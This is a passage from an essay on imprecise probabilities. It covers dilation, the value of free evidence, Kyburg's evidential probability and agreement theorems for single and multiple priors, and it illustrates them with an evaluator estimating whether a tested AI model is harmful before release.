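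The difference would show as soon as she learned more. Suppose she finds out that 90% of dangerous models test positive, which means that d is +8. Her credence then becomes 18% if her model tested positive and 2% if it tested negative. So although she knows today what range she will report tomorrow, she doesn't know what opinion she will hold, and therefore has none to adopt under Reflection.

White could reply that Reflection should apply to ranges as well. But Reflection works for a single prior because its probability today is the average of its possible later ones. For a range, averaging implies only that today's range can't extend beyond the lowest and highest bounds that the possible findings would produce. A range that is 10% today and 2–18% tomorrow meets this condition.

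The sense that she has *lost* something by looking at the test is harder to shake off. It helps to compare what she would say in four situations:

| What she knows | Her probability of harm |
| --- | --- |
| Neither the result nor d | 10% |
| That d is +8, but not the result | 10% |
| That the result is positive, but not d | 2–18% |
| Both | 18% |

The test result and the value of d are only useful together. Learning d alone would leave her at 10%, and learning the result alone widens her range. Learning both gives her an exact figure other than 10%. So although someone in the third row has a wider range than someone in the first, she is closer to the informed estimate because she needs only one more fact to reach it.

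Bradley and Steele, who put "problem" in quotation marks in their title, examine a change to the updating rule and the restriction on sets of priors mentioned earlier. Either would block White's argument at its first step, but the evaluator may not need either if the step from ranges to opinions fails anyway. In an earlier thesis, Bradley recommends sets of probability measures as a model of belief and defends them against "the so-called problem of dilation".

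None of this helps if she acts on the range alone. A rule that uses only the bounds will treat a positive and a negative result the same way, and she can foresee that too. This is where dilation puts her at a disadvantage, as the discussion of free evidence below shows.

### What a match reveals about the coin

White's other version needs a separate reply because it compares credences in heads and X after a single announcement and doesn't involve tomorrow's range. James Joyce replies to it in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). In a passage that Pedersen and Wheeler quote, Joyce says that one event can be uninformative about another either because the two are independent or because they are linked in a way the evaluator doesn't know. Treating the match and the coin as independent would mean that every prior gives heads 1/2 after a match, and Joyce sees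 no justification for that. He calls the announcement "highly evidentially relevant", even to someone entirely ignorant of X.

If the unknown proposition is replaced with one that has a known probability, say 0.9, a match raises the probability of heads to 0.9, as White and Joyce would both accept. So the coin's fairness alone does not keep the credence in heads at 1/2 once someone has announced a fact that depends on how the coin landed. To keep it there, the evaluator must also give X a credence of exactly 1/2, and the two sides disagree about whether she should do that when she knows nothing about X.

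This makes White's argument less of a refutation than it first appears. Dilation will seem a strange consequence of rejecting the principle of indifference to those who already accept the principle. But the argument doesn't show that evaluators who don't accept it contradict themselves, only that they must deny the plausible claim that the announcement shouldn't change their credence in heads.

Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce each have it half right, and that both go wrong over independence. With a single prior, it doesn't matter which of the following definitions you use. With a set of priors, they come apart:

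- One event is *epistemically irrelevant* to another if learning whether it happened leaves the bounds of the other unchanged.
- Two events are *epistemically independent* if each is irrelevant to the other in this sense.
- Two events are *completely stochastically independent* if they are independent in the ordinary sense under every prior in the set.

Complete stochastic independence implies epistemic independence, but two events can be epistemically independent without being stochastically independent under every prior. One event can also be irrelevant to a second while the second is relevant to the first, in which case the two are not even epistemically independent. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, White assumes that irrelevance is always mutual and that it requires stochastic independence. They also argue that Joyce fails to distinguish *proper* dilation, which arises when the set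 of priors correctly represents what the evaluator knows about how the events are related, from *improper* dilation, which arises when the set misrepresents it.

For the coin and the unknown proposition, they therefore propose a mixed verdict. The match and the toss are dependent, as Joyce says, but a modeller may still declare the match irrelevant to heads, as White wants. Learning that the coin landed heads, however, does dilate the probability of a match. They present this more to show that the framework can accommodate both intuitions than to claim that the model is correct.

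The distinctions are sound, and they don't depend on the characterisation of dilation that Nielsen and Stewart refuted. But I doubt that they rescue the mixed verdict, because White's final claim still holds. After a match, the evaluator knows that heads and X are either both true or both false, so if she keeps heads at exactly 1/2, she has two options, and both are worse than dilation. She can move X to exactly 1/2, which gives her a precise opinion about X from an announcement that carries no information about X. Or she can keep the full range for X, which gives her different credences in two claims she knows to be equivalent.

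Their betting test, which they credit to Clark Glymour, doesn't settle the matter either. You toss a fair coin, and an opponent tosses a coin with a fixed bias that you don't know. The opponent looks at both and announces whether they match. If they do, you guess how your coin landed and win or lose one euro. Pedersen and Wheeler point out that if you choose each guess by tossing another fair coin, you will break even on average whatever the bias, so you can expect to lose nothing by keeping your probability for heads at 1/2.

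But randomising protects you whatever you believe. Someone whose range for heads is 0 to 1 would also randomise if they wanted to guard against the worst case. Someone whose credence is 1/2 has no reason to prefer randomising to guessing heads every time, which is dangerous. If the opponent's coin lands heads only 10% of the time, your coin will have landed heads in only 10% of the matches, and you will lose an average of 80 cents per match. The game therefore gives you a reason to randomise your guesses, but not to have a credence of 1/2.

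The dispute over the painted coin may not matter much for the AI test. Pedersen and Wheeler call the two tosses with an unknown link between them a "clear and uncontroversial case of dilation" and consider it reasonable to dilate there. The AI test has the same structure, because the evaluator doesn't know whether a positive result counts for or against harm.

### Paying to avoid free evidence

I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free evidence never lowers expected value for someone with a single prior. The theorem assumes that she maximises expected value, updates by Bayes' rule, and can take the same actions at the same payoffs whether or not she looks at the evidence. It holds because, whatever she finds out, she can still do what she would have done without looking, so she can't expect to do worse by looking. If some finding would lead her to do something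 better, she expects to gain.

Dilation was first noticed as a problem for this theorem. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Levi and Seidenfeld were the first to observe it, when they reacted to Good's paper, and Good's 1974 reply is the first published record of it.

To see how the theorem fails for a set of priors, suppose that the evaluator in the test example has to decide whether to release the model. Releasing it gains 1 if it causes no harm and loses 7 if it does, so release has an expected value of

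(1 − P(harm)) − 7 × P(harm) = 1 − 8 × P(harm).

Holding the model back is worth 0, and releasing it at a risk of 10% is worth 0.2. The risk is 10% under all of the evaluator's priors, so she releases the model if she has not seen the test.

Now suppose she sees the result first and judges each option by its worst case. Whether the result is positive or negative, the risk could be as high as 18%, and release could be worth as little as 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, so she holds the model back. Seeing the result has led her to exchange an option worth 0.2 under every prior for one worth 0, and she could have predicted this. She would give up as much as 0.2 in value to avoid seeing the result.

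It is easier to see what went wrong by comparing complete plans, which say in advance what she will do after each result:

| Plan | Value if d = +8 | Value if d = 0 | Value if d = −8 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release whatever the result | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Release only after a negative | 0.42 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Release only after a positive | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.42 | −0.22 |
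| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Good's theorem holds in each of the middle columns, where the best plan is always worth at least 0.2 and is worth 0.42 if d is +8 or −8. But she doesn't know which column she is in. If she uses the worst-case rule to choose a plan in advance and sticks to it, she releases the model whatever the result, but if she waits for the result before applying the rule, she never releases it.

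She changes her mind because the worst case comes from the prior with d at +8 after a positive result and from the prior with d at −8 after a negative one. No single prior makes release a bad idea after both results, so she is guarding against a combination that is impossible under all of her priors.

In *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004), Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern argue that people whose uncertainty takes the form of a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they want to predict. The plan in the top row of the table is an example, because it has the best worst case of any plan and someone who follows it doesn't need the test. Pedersen and Wheeler describe Grünwald and Halpern's proposal as a second-order principle for deciding whether updating a given hypothesis on a given piece of evidence is worthwhile. They object that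 such a principle requires an explanation of what the second-order probabilities mean.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld argue in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that the worst-case rule is at fault. If a decision rule makes people give something up to avoid free information, that is a reason to abandon the rule while keeping the set of priors and Bayesian updating. Levi's rule, for instance, permits any option that is best under at least one prior. Release breaks even at a risk of 12.5%, which is within 2–18%, so after either result she may release the model or hold it back. She therefore doesn't have to give up the 0.2.

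Levi's rule also permits her to abandon her original plan and hold the model back after both results, and an evaluator who suspects that she will do so still has a reason to avoid the test. So the reply shows that dilation alone doesn't make the value of information negative, but it doesn't restore Good's guarantee. To restore it, she would need a rule that requires her to carry out her original plan, or some way of binding herself to it.

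The example also favors refusing to look, because the test result is the only information it offers her. If she could then pay a little to find out d, the combination would be worth 0.42 under the priors with d at +8 or −8, and refusing to look would be a poor policy even for someone who hates wide ranges.

### Ignoring evidence that dilates

A more direct way to avoid this problem is to keep the old estimate whenever new evidence would only widen it. The philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory of probability has this effect. His *evidential probabilities* come from known frequencies in reference classes, the groups to which a case belongs. A model that tested positive belongs to the class of similar models and to the smaller class of similar models that tested positive, and the evaluator may know more about one class than the other.

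Roughly, under Kyburg's theory, an evaluator uses the more specific class if the ranges for two classes conflict (neither contains the other). If one range lies inside the other, she uses the narrower one, under a rule called Strength. In the test example, the frequency of harm is exactly 10% in the larger class and between 2% and 18% among the positives. Since 10% lies inside the wider range, her estimate stays at 10% after a positive. The same happens after a negative, and she releases the model and gets her 0.2.

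Pedersen and Wheeler confirm that strict dilation can't occur in Kyburg's theory, although they mention cases in which information from conflicting and rather contrived reference classes still makes an estimate less precise. They add that avoiding strict dilation brings the theory into conflict with Bayesian updating.

Levi's *Direct Inference* (1977) brings out the conflict with an example about a man called Petersen. Petersen is a Swede who lives in Malmö. We know that 90% of Swedes are Protestants, and that the proportion in Malmö is 85%, 91% or 95%, but not which. Strength gives a probability of 90% that Petersen is a Protestant, because 90% lies inside the range for Malmö. Now consider what it would give if we could rule out one of the three figures:

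| Possible figures for Malmö | Range for Malmö | Probability that Petersen is a Protestant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85%, 91% or 95% | 85–95% | 90% |
| 85% or 91% | 85–91% | 90% |
| 85% or 95% | 85–95% | 90% |
| 91% or 95% | 91–95% | 91–95% |

In the last row, 90% lies outside the range for Malmö, so the more specific class wins. The first three rows are the ones that cause trouble. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the Malmö figure is 85%, 91% and 95%. For a Bayesian, the probability that Petersen is a Protestant is the average of the possible figures, weighted by their probabilities. If the average of 85% and 91% is to be 90%, b must be five times a. If the average of 85% and 95% is to be 90%, c must equal a. So the three weights have to be 1/7, 5/7 and 1/7, and the average of all three figures is

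(85% + 5 × 91% + 95%) / 7 ≈ 90.7%.

Strength gives 90% in all three rows. No assignment of probabilities to the three figures does this, so neither a single prior nor a set of priors updated by full conditioning can agree with Strength.

Someone can exploit even a gap of 0.7 points if the evaluator treats all three figures as fair prices, because she will then accept a set of bets on which she should expect to lose whichever figure is right. Suppose tickets cost 0.90 and pay 1 if Petersen is a Protestant. She buys three that count only if the Malmö figure is 85% or 91%, buys three more that count only if it is 85% or 95%, and sells four that count in any case. If the figure is 85%, she loses an average of 0.05 on each of the six tickets she bought and gains an average of 0.05 on each of the four she sold, for a net loss of 0.10. If it is 91% or 95%, only three of the tickets she bought count,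 and she loses an average of 0.01 overall at 91% and 0.05 at 95%.

Kyburg could refuse these trades. Strength determines the probability on a given body of evidence, and a supporter needn't use the probability she would adopt after learning something as her price today for a bet that depends on what she would learn. This position is consistent, but it abandons the link between present and future opinions that Bayes' rule provides, and White's argument from foresight depended on a link of that kind.

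The same example applies to AI tests if "Protestant" is replaced with "harmless" and "lives in Malmö" with "tested positive". The overall risk is 10%, and the risk among models that test positive is 15%, 9% or 5%. An evaluator who ignores the positive result because 10% lies inside 5–15% is inconsistent in the same way, since the weights that fit her other two answers imply a risk of about 9.3%.

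In the original test example, ignoring the result doesn't cause a contradiction by itself, because a single prior with d at 0 would also give 10% after either result. But an evaluator who ignores the result acts as though she knew the test was uninformative, when she knows only that it might count in either direction.

Ignoring evidence is also risky if it means forgetting it. Suppose an evaluator hears that the coin matches X, sets the announcement aside because it would dilate her credence in heads, and later learns that X is true. Together the two facts prove that the coin landed heads, but if she has discarded the first, her credence in heads is still 1/2. Kyburg's theory avoids this problem because it recalculates from the total evidence each time, but a simpler policy of discarding any evidence that would cause dilation does not.

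An agreement theorem holds for evaluators who all ignore dilating evidence, so this policy has some appeal for people who want to avoid disagreement. But an evaluator who only wants to stop dilation from ruining her decisions doesn't need to ignore the evidence. She can commit in advance to releasing the model whatever the test shows, which is worth 0.2 under every prior, and still report 2–18% when asked for the risk.

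## Agreement theorems, from one shared prior to sets of priors

Suppose Ann has seen the result of the AI test and puts the risk at 2–18%. Ben has the same set of priors but hasn't seen the result, and he puts the risk at exactly 10%. They tell each other these figures, and neither has a reason to change their estimate, since Ann would have reported 2–18% whatever the test showed. A theorem that Aumann proved in 1976 implies that they could not continue to disagree like this if they shared a single prior instead of a set. Economists have since extended the theorem to sets of priors, but the extended version guarantees much less.

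### Aumann's theorem

A posterior probability is the probability someone gives a hypothesis after updating on her evidence. The theorem is: *if two people have the same prior, and their posterior probabilities for a hypothesis are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.*

Ann and Ben each have a partition of the states of the world into cells. Each learns which of their own cells contains the true state and updates by Bayes' rule. Wherever one of Ann's cells overlaps one of Ben's, the overlap must have a prior probability above zero.

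The proof requires a test for common knowledge. Ann can't rule out any state in her own cell. In each of those states, Ben can't rule out any state in the cell of his that contains it, and so on. Let C be the set of states that such a chain can reach from the true one. Aumann shows that a fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in C. Since each step of the chain takes in whole cells, C is a union of Ann's cells and also a union of Ben's.

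Now suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives a hypothesis H the probability a. She must then give it that probability in every one of her cells A₁, A₂, … within C, so for each cell

p(H and Aⱼ) = a × p(Aⱼ).

Adding these equations gives p(H and C) = a × p(C), so p(H | C) = a. If it is also common knowledge that Ben's probability is b, the same addition over his cells gives p(H | C) = b, so a = b.

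The key step in the proof is that if H has the same probability given each cell, it also has that probability given their union. Someone who would put a risk at 30% after any of several mutually exclusive findings should also put it at 30% if she learns only that one of them has occurred. The shared prior matters only at the end, where a and b both equal p(H | C), so Ann and Ben could have different opinions about much else.

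Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is so easy. The premise that the two people's probabilities are common knowledge is harder to satisfy. In the four-state example from the first section, the chain from the true state reaches state 4, where the second person's probability would have been 1, so their actual probability of 1/3 was not common knowledge.

### Exchanging probabilities until they match

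Aumann suggests that posteriors become common knowledge if people trust each other and announce them. But hearing Ben's posterior may lead Ann to change hers, so the ones they announced may already be out of date. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) examines what happens if they keep exchanging updated posteriors. *Rational dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) describes the procedure as a conversation in which one person states a probability, the other replies with a probability that may take the first into account, and they continue until neither changes their mind. The 1982 paper showed that such conversations always end and that the two people then agree.

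For example, suppose there are nine equally probable states, numbered 1 to 9. The hypothesis is that the state is 3 or 4, and the true state is 1. Ann and Ben have these partitions:

| Ann's cell | Her probability | Ben's cell | His probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/2 |
| {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | {5, 6, 7, 8} | 0 |
| {7, 8, 9} | 0 | {9} | 0 |

They take turns to announce their current probabilities, starting with Ann:

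| Announcement | States it rules out for everyone | States left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1–6 |
| Ben: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1–4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4 | 1–3 |
| Ben: 1/3 | none | 1–3 |

Ann's second announcement repeats her first, yet it changes Ben's probability. By then both know that the state is between 1 and 4. If the state were 4, Ann would have started with the cell {4, 5, 6}, Ben's announcement would have eliminated 5 and 6, and she would now say 1. Because she says 1/3 instead, Ben can rule out state 4, and his probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

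With finitely many states, the announcements must eventually stop being informative, since each informative one eliminates at least one state. Ann's probability is then the same in every remaining state, and so is Ben's. Both probabilities are therefore common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Agreement can take many rounds, and people who repeat conflicting probabilities are not necessarily at a stalemate. According to the abstract of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, for any number n there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree. If Ann and Ben announced their numbers simultaneously in the nine-state case, they would say 1/3 and 1/2 in each of the first two rounds, and both would say 1/3 in the third.

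People can agree on a probability that their combined evidence doesn't support. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, Ann sees one and Ben sees the other, and the hypothesis is that they match. Both say 1/2, which is common knowledge from the start because each would say it whatever they had seen. If they described their coins instead, they would know whether the coins matched. The 1982 paper calls such discrepancies rare and shows that, with probability 1, a single step of the procedure leads to the probability that direct communication would give. The example depends on the coins being exactly fair. If Ben's coin landed heads 50.1% of the time, Ann would say 50.1% after seeing heads and 49.9% after seeing tails, and Ben could tell from her number which she had seen. He couldn't tell if Ann rounded to the nearest percentage point, as most people who report risks do.

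Aumann connects the theorem with the Delphi technique, in which a panel of experts give estimates, see a summary of the others' answers, and revise. According to Aumann, reconciling opinions this way makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if the experts differ because of "innate" differences in their priors, since exchanging information would not remove that disagreement.

### Extending the theorem to sets of priors

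Atsushi Kajii and Takashi Ui adapted the theorem to sets of priors in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (2005) and *Interim Efficient Allocations under Uncertainty* (2009). In *Agreeing to Disagree with Multiple Priors*, Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva (2010) then proved a version with simpler conditions, for sets of priors that are closed (they include their limits) and connected (they form a single piece).

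*Suppose that Ann's and Ben's sets of priors are closed and connected and have at least one member in common. If both use full conditioning, and their sets of posterior probabilities for H are common knowledge, then those two sets have at least one value in common.*

Having at least one value in common is called partial agreement. Kajii and Ui's 2005 result required Ann and Ben to have the same set of priors and assumed directly that their posterior probabilities filled closed intervals. Kajii and Ui's 2009 result needed only overlapping sets of priors and allowed any updating rule, but it required the resulting sets of probability functions to be closed and convex. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva's version, which applies to full conditioning, places the conditions on the priors, so we can check them before anyone receives evidence.

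Aumann's proof doesn't carry over directly to sets of priors, because the set of posterior probabilities can be the same in every cell even when the posteriors from individual priors differ between cells. In the test example, the set is 2–18% after either result, but only the prior with d = 0 gives the same value after both.

However, a weaker form of the addition still works. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior probabilities for H run from a lowest value l to a highest value u. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva's lemma, whose argument they credit to Kajii and Ui, is that every prior in her set then gives H a probability between l and u conditional on C. To prove it, take any of her priors p. In each of her cells within C,

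l × p(Aⱼ) ≤ p(H and Aⱼ) ≤ u × p(Aⱼ).

Adding over the cells gives

l × p(C) ≤ p(H and C) ≤ u × p(C),

and dividing by p(C) puts p(H | C) between l and u. The prior's value on the union is an average of its values in the cells, and an average can't lie outside the limits of what it averages.

To prove the theorem, we take a prior that belongs to both Ann's set and Ben's. By the lemma, its value for p(H | C) lies within both Ann's range and Ben's. We still have to show that some prior in Ann's set gives H that value after her evidence, and the same for Ben. Every finding has a positive probability under every prior, so the posterior probability varies continuously with the prior. If the set of priors is closed and has no gaps, the posterior probabilities fill the whole range from l to u. The value p(H | C) is therefore in both Ann's and Ben's sets of posterior probabilities.

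### Why gaps in the set matter

Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva show with an example that connectedness is necessary. Ann and Ben share a set that contains just two priors. Relabelled as a test for a harm, these are:

| | Harm, positive | Harm, negative | No harm, positive | No harm, negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior p₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Prior p₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Under p₁, the test is positive exactly when the harm will occur, and under p₂, exactly when it will not. Ann sees the result. If it is positive, the harm has probability 1 under p₁ and 0 under p₂, and if it is negative, the probabilities are reversed. Either way, her set of posterior probabilities is {0, 1}. Ben does not see the result, and the harm has probability 1/2 under both priors, so his set is {1/2}. All this is common knowledge, yet the two sets share no value.

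Adding every mixture of p₁ and p₂ to the set of priors fills the gap between them. A mixture with weight w on p₁ gives harm probability w after a positive and 1 − w after a negative. Ann's posterior probabilities then cover everything from 0 to 1, including Ben's 1/2, so Ann and Ben partially agree.

The gap doesn't change the bounds. Ann's lower probability is 0 and her upper probability is 1 with or without the mixtures, so her range contains 1/2 in both cases. More generally, the lemma doesn't require connected sets. If two evaluators have a prior in common and their sets of posterior probabilities are common knowledge, their ranges must overlap. The extra condition matters only if we want the overlap to contain a probability that is in both evaluators' sets.

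### How little partial agreement requires

Partial agreement is very weak. A range of 0–100% partially agrees with any opinion. For Ann and Ben, from the start of this section, the theorem establishes only that Ann's range of 2–18% includes Ben's exact 10%. Ann's upper bound is still almost twice Ben's figure, and in the release decision from the previous section, the worst-case rule would lead Ann to hold the model back and Ben to release it.

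If the two sets of priors only overlap, the agreement can be even weaker. Suppose neither evaluator has private evidence. Ann's priors put a risk at 1–10%, Ben's put it at 10–40%, and they share one prior that puts it at 10%. They satisfy the theorem, although Ann thinks the risk is at most 10% and Ben thinks it is at least 10%.

The common value is the probability that a shared prior gives the hypothesis on the common information alone. The test result is not common knowledge between Ann and Ben, so the risk given the common information stays at its pre-test value of 10%. Unlike the people in the nine-state example, they didn't reach partial agreement by learning from each other. They already shared the 10% value, and Ann's evidence spread her range around it.

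If Ann and Ben share many priors, the theorem guarantees that their ranges have more values in common. When the shared priors give a risk of 5–20% on the common information, both ranges must contain all of 5–20%. Their bounds may still differ even if they share all their priors, but Zhang and colleagues show that, under some standard conditions, this requires dilation.

People who differ on probabilities may still hope to agree on what to do. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describe theorems by Jonathan Cave, Michael Bacharach and Dov Samet that replace probabilities with decisions. In these theorems, like-minded people can't have common knowledge that their decisions differ. Being like-minded involves a version of the sure-thing principle, which is roughly that if you would make the same decision whichever of several findings you learned, you should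 also make it knowing only that one of them is true. Under the worst-case rule, Ann violates this principle, because she would hold the model back after either test result but release it without seeing the test. She and Ben can therefore have common knowledge that she would hold the model back and he would release it, even though they have the same priors and decision rule.

### What has to be common knowledge

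Aumann's theorem explicitly assumes common knowledge of two probabilities, but the proof also uses common knowledge of other things. Aumann acknowledges one of these, that Ann and Ben must know each other's partitions. He argues that this involves no loss of generality, because a full description of a state of the world includes how each person gets information in it.

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four more assumptions. It must be common knowledge:

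- which prior the two people share;
- that each of them updates it by conditioning on their evidence;
- that if either of them knows something, they know that they know it;
- that they update only on true propositions.

For each assumption, Lederman constructs an example in which the assumption is not common knowledge and people with a common prior have common knowledge of different posteriors. In one example, two people called Evens and Odds consider six states, numbered 1 to 6. Evens gives each state the same prior probability and learns whether the state is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. Odds learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. If the state is 1, 2 or 3, Odds has the same prior as Evens. If it is 4, 5 or 6, Odds has a different prior, which gives state 5 a probability of 4/9 and each other state 1/9.

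The hypothesis is that the number is even. Evens always gives it a probability of 1/2. Odds gives it 1/3 in {1, 2, 3}, because one of the three states is even. In {4, 5, 6}, Odds gives it (1/9 + 1/9) / (6/9), which is also 1/3. So these two probabilities are common knowledge in every state.

Suppose the true state is 1. Evens and Odds then have the same prior, and Odds knows it. But Odds can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Evens couldn't rule out state 4, where Odds would have the other prior. So Odds doesn't know that Evens knows that they share a prior. If it had been common knowledge that Odds always used the equal prior, Odds's probability would have been 1/3 in {1, 2, 3} and 2/3 in {4, 5, 6}, so that probability would not have been common knowledge.

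Lederman adds that common knowledge of sharing *some* prior isn't enough, because people must also have common knowledge of which prior it is. This is a serious limitation in practice. Two evaluators with the same training might well have similar priors, and might even take this for granted about each other, but they are much less likely to both be able to write down the prior function. A set of priors is even harder to write down.

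Lederman defends the view that a body of evidence supports only one rational opinion. Critics object that scientists and jurors may discuss a question at length, know each other's opinions and still disagree without seeming irrational. They argue that if there were only one rational prior, Aumann's theorem would rule out such disagreement among rational people. Lederman's examples show that the scientists could all have the one rational prior and still disagree openly, as long as some of the background assumptions were not common knowledge.

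### Reporting each prior separately

In a footnote, Lederman claims that Aumann's theorem extends straightforwardly to sets of priors, so that if two people's sets of posterior values are common knowledge, those sets must be identical. Lederman's reason is that the original theorem holds for each prior in the set. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva's example contradicts the claim, since the two people's sets of posterior values are {0, 1} and {1/2}, and both are common knowledge. The test example also contradicts it, using a connected set of priors that each give every combination of harm and test result a positive probability.

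The original theorem applies to a prior in the set only if the posterior from that prior is common knowledge. Ben may know that Ann's values run from 2% to 18% without knowing which prior gives which value, and that is what depends on the test result.

If Ann reported each prior's value separately, the claim would be right. Pacuit and Yang use a representation of this kind in one of their examples, which treats the values from two priors as an ordered pair. Suppose Ann gives her value for d = +8 first and her value for d = −8 second:

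| | Ann's pair | Ben's pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test positive | (18%, 2%) | (10%, 10%) |
| Test negative | (2%, 18%) | (10%, 10%) |

Ben can infer the result from her pair, and he moves to the same pair. If she reports only that her values are 2% and 18%, he learns nothing. So evaluators who share a set of priors can keep disagreeing about their ranges, because a range doesn't show which prior gives which number. They would avoid this by publishing a table of assumptions and the risk that follows from each, if they could identify the priors they share.

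Pacuit and Yang mainly ask how little structure beliefs need for a theorem like Aumann's to hold. They replace probabilities with plausibility values, which need not be numbers and can't always be ranked against each other. The pair (1/4, 2/3), for instance, is neither higher nor lower than (1/2, 1/2). Suppose each of several mutually exclusive findings would put the plausibility of a hypothesis between two limits. One of the conditions they call crucial is that learning that one of these findings is true, but not which, would also put it between those limits. The lemma for sets of priors uses the same averaging principle.

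### Evidence that both people had ruled out

Aumann's theorem assumes that all possible findings have positive probability. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) shows how badly agreement can fail without this assumption. In its framework, a person has a separate probability function for each body of evidence she might receive, rather than a single prior, and a chain rule ties these functions together. This lets her have definite opinions after receiving evidence to which she had given probability zero.

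In their example there are four states, a, b, c and d, and Ann and Ben both start certain that the state is d. Ann will learn whether it is in {a, d} or {b, c}, and Ben will learn whether it is d. The true state is b. Ann learns "b or c" and becomes certain of b, while Ben learns "not d" and becomes certain of c, so Ann gives b probability 1 and Ben gives it 0. Both are certain of each other's probabilities, certain that the other is certain of them, and so on. They had the same prior, but it did not constrain what they should think if d turned out to be false.

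Yang and Brandenburger restore agreement with three conditions. First, each person must be certain of her own probabilities. Second, she must treat anything she is certain of as part of her information. Third, both people must have the same conditional probabilities given the smallest event that contains the true state and could be evidence for both. In the example, the second condition makes "b or c" possible evidence for both Ann and Ben. Given that evidence, Ann would be certain of b and Ben would be certain of c. They therefore violate the third condition, because their opinions already differed despite their common prior.

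People who start with completely different opinions can also end up agreeing. In another of their examples, Ann starts out certain that the state is a or b, and Ben starts out certain that it is c or d. The true state is a, and both learn "a or b". Both then give a probability of 1/2. A common prior is therefore not necessary for agreement, and it is not sufficient once people learn something they had ruled out. Agreement depends on whether people would interpret their common information in the same way, and the last line of Aumann's proof requires that they would.

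### Nearly common knowledge

People rarely know for certain what others know, but if they share a single prior, small doubts allow only small disagreements. Say that something is common p-belief if, roughly, everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. Pacuit and Yang cite a theorem by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, which Zvika Neeman later refined: if two people's posteriors are common p-belief, they differ by at most 1 − p. If p is 95%, the posteriors differ by at most five percentage points.

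Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure the shortfall from common knowledge with two numbers. They consider an event B that serves as the common background. Each person must be able to recognise B approximately, by way of an event that they can identify exactly and that differs from B by at most a share δ of B's probability. The fact in question must also hold throughout B, except for a share ε of it. If the fact is that Ann's probability is a and Ben's is b, then

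|a − b| ≤ (2δ + ε) / (1 + δ),

as long as 3δ + 2ε is at most 1. If δ and ε are both 1%, Ann and Ben can differ by about three percentage points. With both at zero, the formula gives Aumann's theorem.

These bounds limit the difference in percentage points, so they are less reassuring for small risks than for large ones. A gap of three points is minor if the risk is around 50%, but with the same gap Ann could put a risk at 1% while Ben puts it at almost 4%.

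Pawlowitsch and colleagues give another bound for people who can predict each other's probabilities fairly well. If the mean squared error of each person's prediction is at most ε, then the mean squared difference between their probabilities is at most 2√(ε × v), where v is the variance of whatever they are estimating. For a harm with a 10% probability, v is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the typical prediction error is one percentage point, ε is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.006. Its square root is about 0.077, so the theorem still allows a typical difference of nearly eight percentage points.

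### Hidden numbers and imprecise credences

The formula with δ and ε also applies when Ann's probability isn't public but it is nearly common knowledge that her probability lies in some interval. Pawlowitsch and colleagues include intervals partly because, in models with a continuum of possible probabilities, any exact value usually has probability zero. They find that when δ and ε are zero, an interval commonly known to contain Ann's probability must overlap with one commonly known to contain Ben's.

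This closely resembles the result for sets of priors, and both rely on averaging over cells, but the intervals mean different things. Here Ann has one prior and one probability, and the interval describes what other people know about that probability. It can be wider than necessary without being wrong. If her probability is 18%, it lies between 2% and 18%, and also between 2% and 30%. If she instead has an imprecise credence of 2–18%, the bounds are part of her opinion, and 2–30% would misreport it.

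The difference also affects what happens if Ann and Ben keep talking. Suppose first that they share the single prior with d at +8, and that the test was positive. Ann says only that her probability is between 2% and 18%. She could have said this after either result, so Ben stays at 10%. When he asks for the exact figure, she says 18%. He infers that the test was positive and moves to 18% too.

Now suppose they share the whole set of priors, with d anywhere from −8 to +8. Ann again says 2–18%, and Ben again asks for the exact figure. She doesn't have one, so she can only repeat her range, and Ben stays at 10%.

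## Why shared priors still allow different bounds

Ann and Ben end at 2–18% and 10%, although they have the same set of priors and update in the same way. With a single shared prior, they would have ended with the same number. Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to dilation. If two evaluators share a set of priors, use full conditioning and exchange ranges until neither can learn more from them, their bounds can differ only if at least one evaluator's remaining private evidence dilates the hypothesis.

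### Exchanging ranges until nothing changes

The exchange adapts the conversations that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied, with ranges in place of single probabilities. Ann and Ben have common knowledge of their set of priors, of the partitions they learn from and of the fact that both use full conditioning. Every combination of their possible findings has a probability above zero under every prior. They then proceed as follows:

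1. Ann and Ben each update the shared set on their own finding and work out a range for the hypothesis.
2. They announce their ranges at the same time.
3. Ben goes through the findings Ann might have made and rules out any that would have led her to announce a different range. Ann does the same for Ben's findings.
4. They both update on the states that are left, which are now common knowledge, and return to step 2.
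5. They stop when a round of announcements rules out nothing.

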